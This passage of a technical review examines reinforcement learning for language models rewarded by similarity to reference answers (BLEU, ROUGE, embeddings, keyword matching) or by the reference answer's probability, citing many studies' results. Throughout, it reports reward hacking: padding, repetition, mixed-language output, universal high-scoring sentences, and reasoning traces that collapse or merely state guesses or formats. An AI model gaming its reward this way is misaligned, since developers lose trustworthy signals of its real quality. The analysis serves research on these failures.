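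Whole-text embedding similarity compares one vector per text, so changing a number can have little effect on the score if the topic stays the same. The formula has no term for the output's length or language. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used this kind of reward to teach a model Tibetan. Because their encoder covers several languages, they expected that a policy could score well with text that mixes Tibetan and Chinese. They added a check of the script used, and set the reward to 1.5 times the rescaled similarity, plus 1 if the output is consistently Tibetan. The check is not quite the hard constraint they describe, because a mixed-language output with perfect similarity would earn 1.5, more than a pure Tibetan output whose rescaled similarity is below one third.

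### The early record

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues first trained small networks to predict reference texts word by word, then gradually switched to reinforcement learning with the evaluation metric as the reward. BLEU on German–English translation rose from 17.7 to 20.7, and ROUGE-2, which counts matching two-word sequences, rose from 13.0 to 16.2 on summarisation. They reported no human ratings, so the experiment showed that a network can learn to raise its score, but not whether people would find its translations and summaries better.

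*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes using reinforcement learning to improve a translation system's score on a metric similar to BLEU. The metric takes the lower of precision and recall, which removes the incentive to pad translations. On English–French translation, BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters, scoring 500 sentences from 0 to 6, gave the system 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after it.

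In summarisation the gap was much wider. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 35.5 to 39.1, but when people rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18 and relevance from 7.14 to 6.32. Many of the reinforcement-learning summaries ended in truncated sentences. A third model, trained on both the ROUGE reward and the supervised objective, scored only 36.9 on ROUGE-L, but people found it the most readable of the three, at 7.04. The supervised objective kept the text fluent, which was not necessary for a high ROUGE-L score.

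Work on image captioning similarly found that two metrics complement each other. CIDEr compares a caption's word sequences with those in several human captions, giving rare sequences more weight. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2017) used CIDEr as the reward and raised the best published CIDEr score from 104.9 to 114.7. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that captions describe, and ignores grammar. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient Optimization of SPIDEr* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) found that rewarding SPICE alone produced detailed captions full of repeated phrases. Adding CIDEr to the reward removed much of the repetition, and raters strongly preferred the resulting captions to those from supervised training.

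Even where scores improved, the reward may not have been the cause. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2020) replaced the BLEU reward with a constant, which contains no information about quality, and still saw a comparable gain in BLEU. With few samples and no baseline, training reinforces whatever the system happens to write. This is mostly output it already assigned high probability, so its probabilities become more concentrated, which alone can improve translations. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) repeated the tests in more configurations and found evidence against this explanation, particularly when the system had to adapt to a new kind of text. The simplest version of this effect cannot occur with GRPO, which learns nothing from identical rewards.

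In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) varied how strongly they optimised for ROUGE by sampling different numbers of summaries and keeping the one with the best score. People then judged the chosen summaries. As the number of samples grew, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than when the researchers selected with a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences. ROUGE matched people's preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from a supervised model, but in only about 50%, no better than chance, for summaries from their best model.

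A learned metric does not necessarily remove the problem. BLEURT is an encoder fine-tuned to predict human ratings of a translation from the translation and its reference. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation systems to maximise it. The systems learned to produce sentences that scored well whatever the source text was. These sentences need not resemble the reference at all, so copying does not explain their scores. The researchers attributed the result partly to biases in the data used to train BLEURT.

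### BLEU with larger pretrained models

The results were different when researchers used BLEU to reward models that had already been trained on much of the web. Chang and colleagues trained three such models for 1,250 steps on 5,000 prompts, sampling eight answers to each. GPT-4.1-mini judged the quality of the models' answers on four benchmarks of general requests. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 34.3 before this training and 44.6 after training with the BLEU reward. Training with a reward model instead raised its average to 45.9.

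They also ran a control that bears on the doubt about constant rewards, replacing BLEU with random numbers. The same model then reached only 35.3, and the 3-billion-parameter version fell from 30.1 to 25.8, so the information in the BLEU scores mattered here. It is less clear that reinforcement learning mattered, because supervised fine-tuning on the same reference answers for the same number of steps gave 45.8 on the larger model and 37.7 on the smaller one, which reached 33.8 with BLEU.

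*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* compared a new reward with BLEU and got a less favourable result for BLEU. The same 7-billion-parameter model scored 31.6 on a different set of benchmarks when trained with BLEU as the reward, compared with 36.3 after supervised fine-tuning and 37.3 when trained with a reward model.

The choice of prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Chang and colleagues trained on the prompts where the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores, whereas the later experiment used random prompts. In a smaller test by Chang and colleagues with 1,000 prompts, the average score was 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones and 33.4 with the easiest, which was slightly below the starting model's score. On a hard prompt, the starting model often misses the request altogether, and in one case it answered a request for a headline with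 code. BLEU can easily separate such an answer from a relevant one. On an easy prompt, all eight answers are probably relevant, so the differences in BLEU mostly reflect wording, and GRPO magnifies them.

Training also produced some habits that the reference answers don't explain. After BLEU training, 27% of the larger model's answers and 52% of the smaller one's began with "Certainly!", though fewer than 1% of the references contain the word. Chang and colleagues doubt this is an exploit, since BLEU barely rewards it, and suspect that training amplified a latent habit of the Qwen models. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, so it could amplify the phrase without any reward for the phrase itself.

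Almost all of these runs trained models to answer directly, without a reasoning trace. When Chang and colleagues required a trace and computed BLEU on the final answer alone, the average fell from 45.3 to 38.6. Memory limits forced them to halve the batch size for that run, so the trace may not be the only cause of the drop. Still, there is much better evidence that BLEU can train instruction following than that it can train reasoning.

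### Padding for recall

The new reward in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* keeps only part of the reference. A language model lists the key points of the reference answer and picks out short keywords for each, about 15% of the text in all. For one key point, let $K_z$ be the series of keyword occurrences in the reference and $K_y$ the series in the output. The score is

$$\frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of } K_z \text{ and } K_y}{\max(|K_z|, |K_y|)}$$

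and the content reward averages this over the key points. The other half of the reward checks style. The language model writes small programs that test properties of the reference such as its length and its headings, and the policy earns points for passing them.

The denominator penalises padding. If the reference mentions four keywords once each and the output mentions each twice, the common subsequence still has four items, but the output's series has eight, so the score is 0.5. A plain count of the keywords present would give the output full marks.

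In an ablation, that plain count replaced the ordered match, and the policy started to write excessively long answers that covered more keywords. Its average on five benchmarks dropped from 31.1 to 17.8, about the same as the 18.1 it scored with no content reward. Accuracy also fell from 37.7% to 29.0% on IFEval, which uses programs instead of a judge to test whether answers follow instructions. Some of the style programs test length, but they were apparently not enough to stop the padding.

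Matching keywords in order prevents one kind of padding but not others. Sentences without keywords don't affect the content score, so only the style checks discourage them. And if the keywords for the drug trial were "lower", "blood pressure" and "40 patients", an answer that left out the "not" would still get full marks for content.

Another way to narrow an overlap metric is to count only the words where an error matters most. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to reconstruct short texts from the internal activations that those texts produce in another language model. They sampled eight reconstructions of each text, scored them, and then used preference training, which makes the better of two outputs more likely and the worse one less likely. One of their rewards was the F1 score on only proper nouns and numbers. Others depended on whether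 a second model could answer questions about the original from the reconstruction.

| Reward | Gist recovered | Detail recovered | F1 on names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| before preference training | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 |
| names and numbers | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 |
| questions about the gist | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 |

Rewarding names and numbers improved that score slightly but left the recovered meaning unchanged. Rewarding answers to questions about the gist improved both measures of meaning but lost some names and numbers. These gains in meaning call for some caution, because the same judge model produced both the reward and the test scores.

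In a separate test on clinical summaries, the model recovered the patient's main complaint more often after four rounds of preference training on a mixture of these rewards (0.51, up from 0.38), according to a judge not used in training. But in a rule-based check, its accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 0.96 to 0.70, the rate for guessing without any text. Accuracy on age, within two years, fell from 0.49 to 0.27. On the study's main test set, the share of reconstructions made up largely of repeated phrases rose from under 1% to 28% over the same four rounds.

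### Embeddings compared with overlap

The most direct comparison of an embedding reward with ROUGE comes from Pappone and colleagues, who trained an Italian medical-school tutor. Three language models compared explanations in pairs, and their choices determined Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The model trained with the embedding reward scored 1554, the one trained with ROUGE-L scored 1507, and the original model scored 1467. A model trained with both rewards scored 1542.

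The 47-point gap implies an expected win rate of about 57%, so the advantage over ROUGE-L is modest. The 87-point gap to the original model overstates the effect of either similarity reward, because reinforcement learning started from a version that had been trained further on textbooks and worked examples. A model with only that further training had a rating of 1485. All the runs also earned rewards for a correct final answer and for the right format. Accuracy was practically the same with embeddings (58.1%) and ROUGE-L (58.0%), so the difference in ratings came from which explanations the judges preferred.

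The scale of the rewards may also have favoured embeddings. The factor of four in the embedding reward spread its scores over most of the range from 0 to 1, while ROUGE-L had no such adjustment. If ROUGE-L scores varied less within a group, the correctness and format rewards would have had more influence on the ROUGE-L run. Pappone and colleagues note that components with different ranges contribute unevenly to the unweighted sum of rewards.

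The Tibetan experiment supports embedding rewards in a different way. In headline writing, the outputs of Zhang and colleagues' model shared fewer word sequences with the references than a supervised model's did, yet language-model judges preferred them by a 16.1% margin in win rate. Copying the expert's phrasing can't explain that result. However, no person rated the headlines in that comparison, and a judge model may respond to the same general features of meaning as an encoder.

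*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports the worst results for similarity rewards among the recent studies. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models, already tuned to follow instructions, on answers from Reddit, an older OpenAI model and web documents. GPT-4 rated the models' answers from 1 to 5. The 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 3.59 to 3.49 with BERTScore as the reward and to 3.37 with ROUGE-L. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 3.21 to 2.47 with BERTScore and to 2.62 with ROUGE-L. When asked to sort some AI technologies into categories, the trained models tended to define each term instead. The share of repeated word pairs almost doubled in the 3-billion-parameter model trained with ROUGE-L.

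The paper's own reward, PrefBERT, is a small encoder that reads the reference and the output together and predicts a quality rating. Training with it raised the larger model's score to 3.98. PrefBERT is built much like BLEURT, so it could have universal answers of its own, but one training pass over about 29,500 prompts did not reveal any. The share of answers with headings, lists or similar markup did rise from 29% to 81%. The raters often found these answers easier to read, so at least part of that change was an improvement.

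### Why the results differ

Li and colleagues suggest that ROUGE-L and BERTScore gave too weak a signal, since the rewards rose by only 0.05 and 0.25 during training. This is probably not the full explanation, because small differences in reward still produce large updates under GRPO. A weak signal should also leave a model's performance roughly unchanged, but the smaller model got much worse.

The references are a better candidate. Supervised fine-tuning on the same references is a rough test of their quality, because it trains the model to reproduce them directly. Each study below uses its own scale, so scores can only be compared within a row.

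| Study and model | Start | Supervised on the references | Overlap reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, 7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 (BLEU) |
| Chang and colleagues, 3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 (BLEU) |
| *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, 7B | 11.6 | 36.3 | 31.6 (BLEU) |
| *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, 3B | 9.6 | 26.7 | 23.8 (BLEU) |
| Li and colleagues, 3B Instruct | 3.59 | 2.59 | 3.37 (ROUGE-L) |
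| Li and colleagues, 1.5B Instruct | 3.21 | 2.57 | 2.62 (ROUGE-L) |

In every row, the overlap reward moved the model's score in the same direction as supervised training did. Training toward the references helped when they were better than what the model already wrote. By GPT-4's ratings, the Instruct models already wrote better answers than many of their references, so becoming more similar to those references lowered their scores. Li and colleagues note that the Reddit answers are casual and that many may be wrong.

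The strength of the starting model can therefore matter in two opposite ways. The model must already be able to write fluent, relevant answers, so that BLEU only has to rank readable ones. Paulus and colleagues' summariser was much weaker, and could raise its ROUGE score by writing less grammatical summaries. But a better model has less to learn from a given reference, and more of the remaining differences in score concern phrasing. The models that Chang and colleagues trained with BLEU all scored below the developer's own Instruct versions. An Instruct model can still benefit from references if they are good and the reward selects what to take from them. The reward in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* raised the 3-billion-parameter Instruct model's score from 29.3 to 36.4.

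The number of references seems to matter less in training than in evaluation. Using one reference instead of three lowered that method's average by only 0.4. In Chang and colleagues' tests on 1,000 prompts, five references gave 44.2 and the single answer supplied with the dataset gave 45.3.

The choice of single reference made a bigger difference. References from o4-mini gave 42.9, while those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model by most measures, gave 34.6, almost no gain over the untrained model. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512 during training, so on a typical prompt it always incurred the brevity penalty. The easiest way to reduce that penalty was to write more. Chang and colleagues also found that BLEU agrees less with human judgments when the reference is much longer than the answers.

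Training length is the hardest of these factors to assess. The recent runs were short, at 1,000 steps for Pappone and colleagues and 1,250 for Chang and colleagues, who list training time among the things they did not fully explore. In Li and colleagues' ROUGE-L run, the reward hardly moved, so the policy was still far from the highest reward it could have reached. Stiennon and colleagues found the decline only because they kept optimizing harder for ROUGE. A BLEU run that shows no decline at 1,250 steps could still decline later.

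### What human ratings add

People noticed faults that both metrics and judge models missed. In addition to the similarity rewards, Li and colleagues tested a general reward model that does not use a reference. The policy trained with it wrote answers averaging 710 words, compared with 194 for the starting model. GPT-4 rated these answers 3.99, the highest score for any trained policy. Four of the study's authors, who did not know which model wrote each answer, rated them 2.55, below the starting model's 3.21. Both GPT-4 and the reward model favored overlong answers, which is a reason for caution about every result above that rests on model judges alone.

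The human ratings are less decisive about the similarity rewards. The same four people gave the ROUGE-L policy 3.31 and the BERTScore policy 3.23, slightly above the starting model, whereas GPT-4 rated both below it. The four people rated answers to at most 150 prompts. If individual ratings vary by about a point, the sampling error on a difference between two models is more than 0.1, so these scores are compatible with no change. The published human average for PrefBERT, 3.36, also can't be right, because it is lower than the average on each of its three datasets (3.5 to 3.6).

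Chang and colleagues' human check has different limitations. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers, one from the BLEU policy and one from the reward-model policy. One rater judged the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second rater preferred the reward-model answer in 47.5% of pairs. Where both raters had a clear preference, they agreed only moderately more often than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.34). The comparison also doesn't measure faults that both policies share. The raters could not judge the "Certainly!" habit, because Chang and colleagues had removed such openings to keep the models anonymous.

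Readers are also unlikely to notice a changed number or a missing negation unless they look up the facts. To check the facts, Chang and colleagues used VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and compares each with web search results. The BLEU policy scored higher than the reward-model policy on two of three question sets and about the same on the third. However, VeriScore only tests whether claims are true, and an answer made up entirely of true claims can still fail to answer the question.

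## Training runs rewarded by the probability of the reference answer

A probability reward scores the policy's reasoning trace by the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's answer after that trace. Unlike a similarity reward, it does not score the answer that the policy wrote, so copying the expert's phrasing into that answer does not increase the reward. The best-documented problem with probability rewards is that the reasoning traces shrank to almost nothing in several runs.

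### From a trace to a reward

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, VeriFree. The policy writes a trace in response to a question and stops at the marker that would open its final answer. As in RLPR, the program inserts the reference answer there and reads off the probabilities of its tokens. The product of these probabilities is both the reward for the trace and the weight on a supervised update that makes the reference answer more likely after that trace.

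The position of the cut matters because a tokenizer may merge the last character of the marker with the characters that follow it. The same marker can then become different tokens before the policy's answer and before the reference answer. Zhou and colleagues cut one character before the end of the marker, where the tokenizer always starts a new token. Training became unstable when they cut after the full marker instead.

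If only one string counts as correct, the probability reward has the same average as an exact-match reward. For example, if the model assigns the reference answer a probability of 0.3 after a given reasoning trace, the exact-match reward is 1 for about three in ten sampled answers and 0 for the rest, while VeriFree's reward is 0.3 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that removing this variation makes the updates less noisy.

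Other methods change how the token probabilities become a reward, and whether the policy also gets a supervised update on the reference answer.

| Method | Reward for a trace | Supervised update |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | product of the token probabilities | weighted by the reward |
| RLPR | mean token probability minus the score without a trace, never below zero | none |
| NOVER | rank within the group by perplexity, adjusted for trace length | none |
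| Log-probability | sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities | full weight |
| JEPO | what the trace adds to the logarithm of the group's average probability | full weight |

JEPO comes from *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *NOVER* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, so a lower value means a better prediction.

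RLPR and NOVER reinforce the policy's own answer together with the reasoning trace, although the reward does not depend on that answer. If the reference answer has a probability of 0.5 after a trace and the policy then writes a wrong answer, that answer gets the same credit as the right one would have.

### Short answers

VeriFree works well when the reference answers are short. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 web questions with answers of fewer than seven tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Accuracy reached 65.9% when a trained judge model supplied the reward instead. The average response grew from 613 to 776 tokens, so the plain probability reward did not shorten the reasoning here.

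Yu and colleagues report that RLPR averaged 53.6 on seven benchmarks, against 49.4 for VeriFree, which they ran themselves from its public code. The gap doesn't show that averaging the reference answer's token probabilities works better than multiplying them, because the two methods also differ in their training questions and supervised updates, and RLPR discards prompts whose outputs all earn similar rewards.

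Kwiatkowski and colleagues provide a better comparison because they varied the reward within a common set-up. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 Instruct and Qwen 2.5 Instruct, on two sets of mathematics problems with short answers, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). Each update used eight problems, with 32 traces per problem. They tested accuracy with both greedy decoding and random sampling from the model's probabilities.

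| Reward | Llama on MATH, greedy | Llama on MATH, sampled | Qwen on DeepScaleR, greedy | Qwen on DeepScaleR, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact match | 42.7% | 41.4% | 38.3% | 38.6% |
| probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 38.7% | 36.8% |
| mean token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 39.2% | 28.8% |
| log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 37.9% | 25.8% |
| supervised, no trace | 14.4% | 10.0% | 11.5% | 6.5% |

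All four rewards lead to about the same greedy accuracy, and most of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. With sampled answers, the log-probability reward falls behind by 7 points in one case and 13 in the other. This pattern matches the arithmetic of the 60/40 example. The mean is not clearly better than the product in greedy accuracy, and it is clearly worse with sampled answers. The runs don't fully test RLPR, because they used its mean but not its subtraction or its filter.

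Models trained with the log-probability reward have lower perplexity on the reference answers. On MATH, Llama's perplexity was 2.2 after log-probability training, 7.1 after probability training and 13.9 after exact-match training. Supervised training without a trace gave 2.6, even though it optimises this measure directly, so the traces must have helped the model predict the answers.

JEPO should fall between the log-probability and the probability rewards, because it averages over several traces before taking the logarithm. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues repeated the runs with four traces per problem, it did in all four combinations of model and dataset. Llama's sampled accuracy on MATH, for example, was 31.8% with the log-probability reward, 35.9% with JEPO and 38.0% with the probability reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspect that sampled answers also explain why the log-probability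 reward did poorly on MATH in Tang and colleagues' tests.

These results do not depend on the supervised update. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) used the log-probability as an ordinary GRPO reward, with no supervised update on the answer. The resulting model averaged 31.5% on seven mathematics and science benchmarks, the same as with a binary reward, and 36.4% on four general-knowledge benchmarks, compared with 34.6% with the binary reward. These scores were measured with greedy decoding, which makes the log-probability reward's main weakness hard to see.

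### Long answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues then trained both models on two sets of about 50,000 longer answers, with four traces per prompt. NuminaProof contains mathematical proofs, and Alpaca contains general instructions with mostly long responses. No program can check these answers, so the researchers measured how well the trained models predicted reference answers held out from training. The table shows the average log-probability per token, where values closer to zero are better, and the trace length in tokens.

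| Training | Llama, proofs | Trace | Qwen, Alpaca | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1.287 | 474 | −1.397 | 84 |
| probability | −1.286 | 470 | −1.298 | 17 |
| mean token probability | −1.116 | 9 | −0.899 | 15 |
| log-probability | −1.112 | 9 | −0.890 | 17 |
| JEPO | −1.110 | 34 | −0.898 | 17 |
| supervised, no trace | −1.113 | 5 | −0.891 | 5 |

The token counts include formatting. The supervised models write no reasoning but still have a counted length of five tokens, so a nine-token trace contains about four tokens of text. Llama's log-probability run on proofs therefore effectively became supervised training, with almost exactly the same result. RLPR uses the mean token probability, which avoids the near-zero rewards produced by multiplying many token probabilities together, but the traces collapsed under it too.

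On proofs, the model kept its traces under the plain probability reward only because it learned nothing from that reward. On Alpaca, the results differed between models. Qwen improved a little, and its traces shrank to 17 tokens. Llama's predictions got worse, from −1.35 to −1.58, and its traces fell from 134 to 59 tokens. Alpaca probably contains enough short answers for the reward to have some effect, but not a reliable one.

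A second measurement suggests that the content of the long traces had little effect on the probability of the proofs, even before training removed the traces. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also averaged the probability of each reference answer over 32 traces before taking the logarithm. When some traces make the answer much more likely than others do, they dominate this average, and the result is clearly higher than for a single trace. After probability training on MATH, Llama's log-probability rose from −1.97 with one trace to −1.32 with 32. On proofs, with traces still averaging 470 tokens, it rose only from −1.286 to −1.285, a difference of about 0.2 in the total log-probability of a 200-token proof.

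### Why the traces shrank

The supervised update trains only the answer, so it cannot shorten the trace directly. The more likely cause of the shortening is that shorter traces received higher rewards. To test this, Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems from the initial Llama model. Among traces for the same problem, the reference answer tended to have a lower log-probability after longer traces, both on proofs and on MATH. The correlation is close to zero when all the proofs are pooled, but training compares traces for the same problem, so it responds to the correlation within each problem.

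When the reward on MATH was the plain probability, the correlation within problems was slightly positive, and the traces did not shrink. The two rewards can give different correlations on the same traces because the logarithm magnifies differences between small probabilities. If a long trace goes wrong and lowers the reference answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001, the probability reward falls by only about 0.01, while the log-probability reward falls by 4.6.

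On mathematics, traces under the log-probability reward shortened early in training and then recovered, but on proofs they never recovered. Llama's traces on MATH started at 327 tokens and ended at 299, and Qwen's on DeepScaleR grew from 218 to 533. Once the model had learned to reason towards the short mathematics answers, longer traces evidently earned more reward.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to keep the proof traces long by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for every token a trace fell short of a threshold. They tried thresholds from 100 to 500 tokens and set the amount to roughly cancel the reward the policy had gained for each token it cut in the first 40 steps. The traces stayed longer, but the model predicted the proofs less well. A stronger KL penalty involved a similar tradeoff. A length requirement can't make the text useful, because a policy can satisfy it with filler.

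They also considered that the model might write less because it initially wasn't used to seeing a trace between a question and its answer. The initial model predicted the reference answers better directly after the question than after one of its own traces. They removed this reason for writing less with a warm start. They collected traces from the initial model and trained it to predict the reference answers after them, without training it to produce the traces. Reinforcement learning from this starting point left Llama with proof traces of about 100 to 200 tokens, but the reasoning wasn't useful, since perplexity still only matched that of supervised training.

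The researchers also propose that a long answer gives the model room for hidden computation. A language model computes internally at every token, so over hundreds of tokens of proof it may do the work that it would otherwise do in a written trace. A one-word answer is too short for this. The researchers suggest testing the idea on datasets with answers of intermediate lengths.

Another, simpler explanation is that the policy predicts each token of a proof given the expert's preceding tokens. By the 150th token, the expert's text has revealed the approach, the notation and most of the intermediate results, so a trace can help only with what remains uncertain. Unlike a short answer such as "42", a proof contains much of its own reasoning. Both explanations imply that traces should matter less as answers get longer, and both are consistent with the near-identical figures for one trace and 32.

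A third possibility is that long traces take more training to become useful, since the model has to learn from a single reward which of several hundred tokens mattered. Kwiatkowski and colleagues find this explanation incomplete. It doesn't explain why traces shortened early in training on mathematics under the log-probability reward alone, and it implies that the length requirement should have helped.

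RLPR's subtraction, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues left out of their mean-probability runs, might have changed the outcome. If the model predicts a proof better without a trace than with one, RLPR gives nearly every trace a reward of zero, whatever its length. Shorter traces then have no advantage, and RLPR's filter discards the prompt because all its rewards are the same. The run would probably stall instead of collapsing, which would at least preserve the model's ability to reason on other questions.

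### Longer training and different data

Tang and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about long answers. They report that JEPO outperforms both supervised training and ordinary reinforcement learning on data that no program can verify, and that traces help with long proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say that Tang's team trained about ten times as long as they did, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, and accept that more computation might have let their own runs overtake supervised training.

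If so, the traces may collapse because the policy learns within a few dozen steps that shorter traces get a higher reward, but might need thousands of steps to learn reasoning that gets a higher reward still. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' proof runs sampled only 32 outputs per update. Once the average trace has four tokens of text, those outputs contain practically no long reasoning to reinforce. A lower learning rate and larger batches would slow the collapse and leave more time for useful traces to appear. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the warm-started runs kept traces of over 100 tokens and still didn't beat supervised training.

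Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning traces can disappear with short answers too. When they trained a Qwen3 base model with JEPO on their web questions, its reasoning shrank to almost no tokens, and it performed worse than before training. LaTRO, a related method with the same unweighted supervised update, behaved similarly. They suspect the cause is noise in the web data combined with this unweighted update. In their example, a trace ends with 7 apples remaining, but the reference answer is 6, and training still pushes the model to write "6" after that trace.

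The kind of question may also matter. One of their training questions asks which hazard class has a black and white label with a skull and crossbones, and another asks which type of star the period-luminosity relation is used for. A model can only recall such facts, so a trace helps little. On a cleaner set of mathematics problems, JEPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a 500-problem test from 73.4% to 83.0%, close to VeriFree's 84.6%. This suggests that models keep their traces when the questions require working out, at least if the reference answers are reliable.

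NOVER's results also suggest that traces can beat supervised training outside mathematics, not just match it. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on free-form science questions, stories, social reasoning and translation. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3% accuracy, compared with 38.9% after supervised training on the same examples. Liu and colleagues checked whether the models' own answers were right, using a judge model for the open-ended questions, whereas Kwiatkowski and colleagues' long-answer results measure only how well their models predicted the reference text. Supervised training optimises that prediction directly, so it is hard to match on this measure, which is a poor guide to which model would write better proofs.

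Supervised training beat NOVER on one of Liu and colleagues' tests, 29.7% to 23.4%. Some questions in this test rest on a false premise, such as asking what a character thought of a conversation they missed. The pretrained model's responses rarely raised the possibility that a question was unanswerable, so NOVER had few such responses to reinforce. A reward with its own supervised update on the reference answer should not have this limitation.

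### Traces that raise the probability without reasoning

NOVER also provides the clearest case of traces that earn reward without working out the answer. When Liu and colleagues trained with only the perplexity reward and a reward for correct formatting, some runs ended in traces with minimal content, such as a keyword naming the question's academic discipline. Such a keyword could plausibly raise the reward by making the field's vocabulary more likely in the answer. Other runs produced very long, garbled text.

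Liu and colleagues attribute both failures to a mismatch between the policy and the model that computes the perplexity. The scoring model starts as a copy of the policy, and if it stays frozen while the policy changes, the policy can learn to write traces that suit only the old copy. They therefore updated the copy gradually, which reduced both failures, although some runs still ended in overlong text.

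NOVER's formula may itself have encouraged long traces. It divides the reference answer's average log-probability per token by $1 + \ln |z|$, where $|z|$ is the length of the trace, before computing the perplexity. With a 500-token trace and a typical answer-token probability of 0.31, the adjusted perplexity is 1.18. With a ten-token trace, the typical probability must be 0.58 to give the same perplexity. Padding the trace therefore improves the score even if it doesn't improve the prediction.

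Two further safeguards counteract this. An efficiency reward gives a trace credit for each other trace in its group that is both longer and worse at predicting the answer, and an output with broken formatting loses all reward for its reasoning. Liu and colleagues report that training with every safeguard in place was stable for over 200,000 steps. The efficiency reward is designed to favour short traces, and the share of traces that only recall a fact rose during training. Accuracy on the general reasoning questions was about the same for traces of 60 to 240 tokens.

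A trace can also raise the reference answer's probability by stating a guess. Stating the answer in the trace isn't necessarily a fault, since sound reasoning usually ends in a conclusion that the final answer repeats. In VeriFree's example about the hazard label, Class 6 appears in the trace before it appears in the answer. But a trace containing only a guess gets the same reward whenever the guess is right, so the reward favors reasoning only to the extent that reasoning reaches the right conclusion more often than guessing does.

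An example that Liu and colleagues offer in support of perplexity illustrates the difficulty. The question asks how the body eliminates excess cholesterol and mentions the "gastrohepatic cycle". The reference answer begins by naming that cycle as the primary mechanism. The trace with the better perplexity, 1.41, opens with almost the same statement, and the final answer then repeats much of the trace. The other trace, at 1.52, starts with the excretion of bile acids instead. Liu and colleagues consider the first trace clearly superior, but it wrongly claims that the small intestine turns cholesterol into bile acids. The second trace correctly says that the liver does this, though it makes a different error about dietary fibre. The first trace may have scored better partly because it already contained a close version of the reference answer's opening sentence.

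Stating the expected format can help too. Suppose the reference answer is "4.2 kJ/mol", in five tokens. The probabilities below are invented.

| Trace | 4 | . | 2 | kJ | /mol | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| irrelevant | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.40 |
| states only the format and unit | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.008 | 0.61 |
| finds the number, leaves the unit open | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.277 | 0.81 |

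When the reward is the mean token probability, the trace that states only the answer's format improves on the irrelevant trace by half as much as the trace that finds the number does. This share is large because the mean counts easy tokens as much as the ones that require reasoning. It falls to about 30% with the log-probability and about 2% with the product. RLPR subtracts the score the answer gets without a trace, but this does not remove the gain, because stating the format also makes it more predictable than it is with no trace. RLPR's filter addresses a different problem by removing prompts on which all traces score alike.

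*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) tries to reduce the influence of the easy tokens. Its method, DRO, measures how much the model's certainty about each reference token varies across the sampled traces, and gives the most variable tokens more weight. This could matter a lot in a long answer. If a good trace raises the probability of ten tokens out of 200 from 0.3 to 0.9, the plain average rises by only 0.03, and small random changes in the other 190 tokens can hide the increase. In simulations, the weighted reward tracked the tokens that depend on reasoning much better than the plain average did, especially when those tokens made up less than a tenth of the answer.

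The weighting gives more weight to tokens whose probability depends on the trace, whatever the reason. In the example above, the unit would also get a high weight if some traces stated it and others didn't. A token's probability may vary because of a calculation, a lucky guess or a formatting hint, and the variance alone isn't enough to identify which.

In the finer-grained version of GeneralThinker, Piao and Park shift credit within a trace towards the tokens that become more likely when the prompt already contains the reference answer. This raised the average on the general benchmarks from 36.4% to 37.0%, and on mathematics and science from 31.5% to 34.0%. But the method has a related weakness, because the tokens whose probability rises most may well be those that state the answer, so it could reward stating the answer more than deriving it. Piao and Park limit the size of the shift and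 never let it reverse the sign of a token's advantage, which they found necessary for stable training.

### Exploit or efficient response

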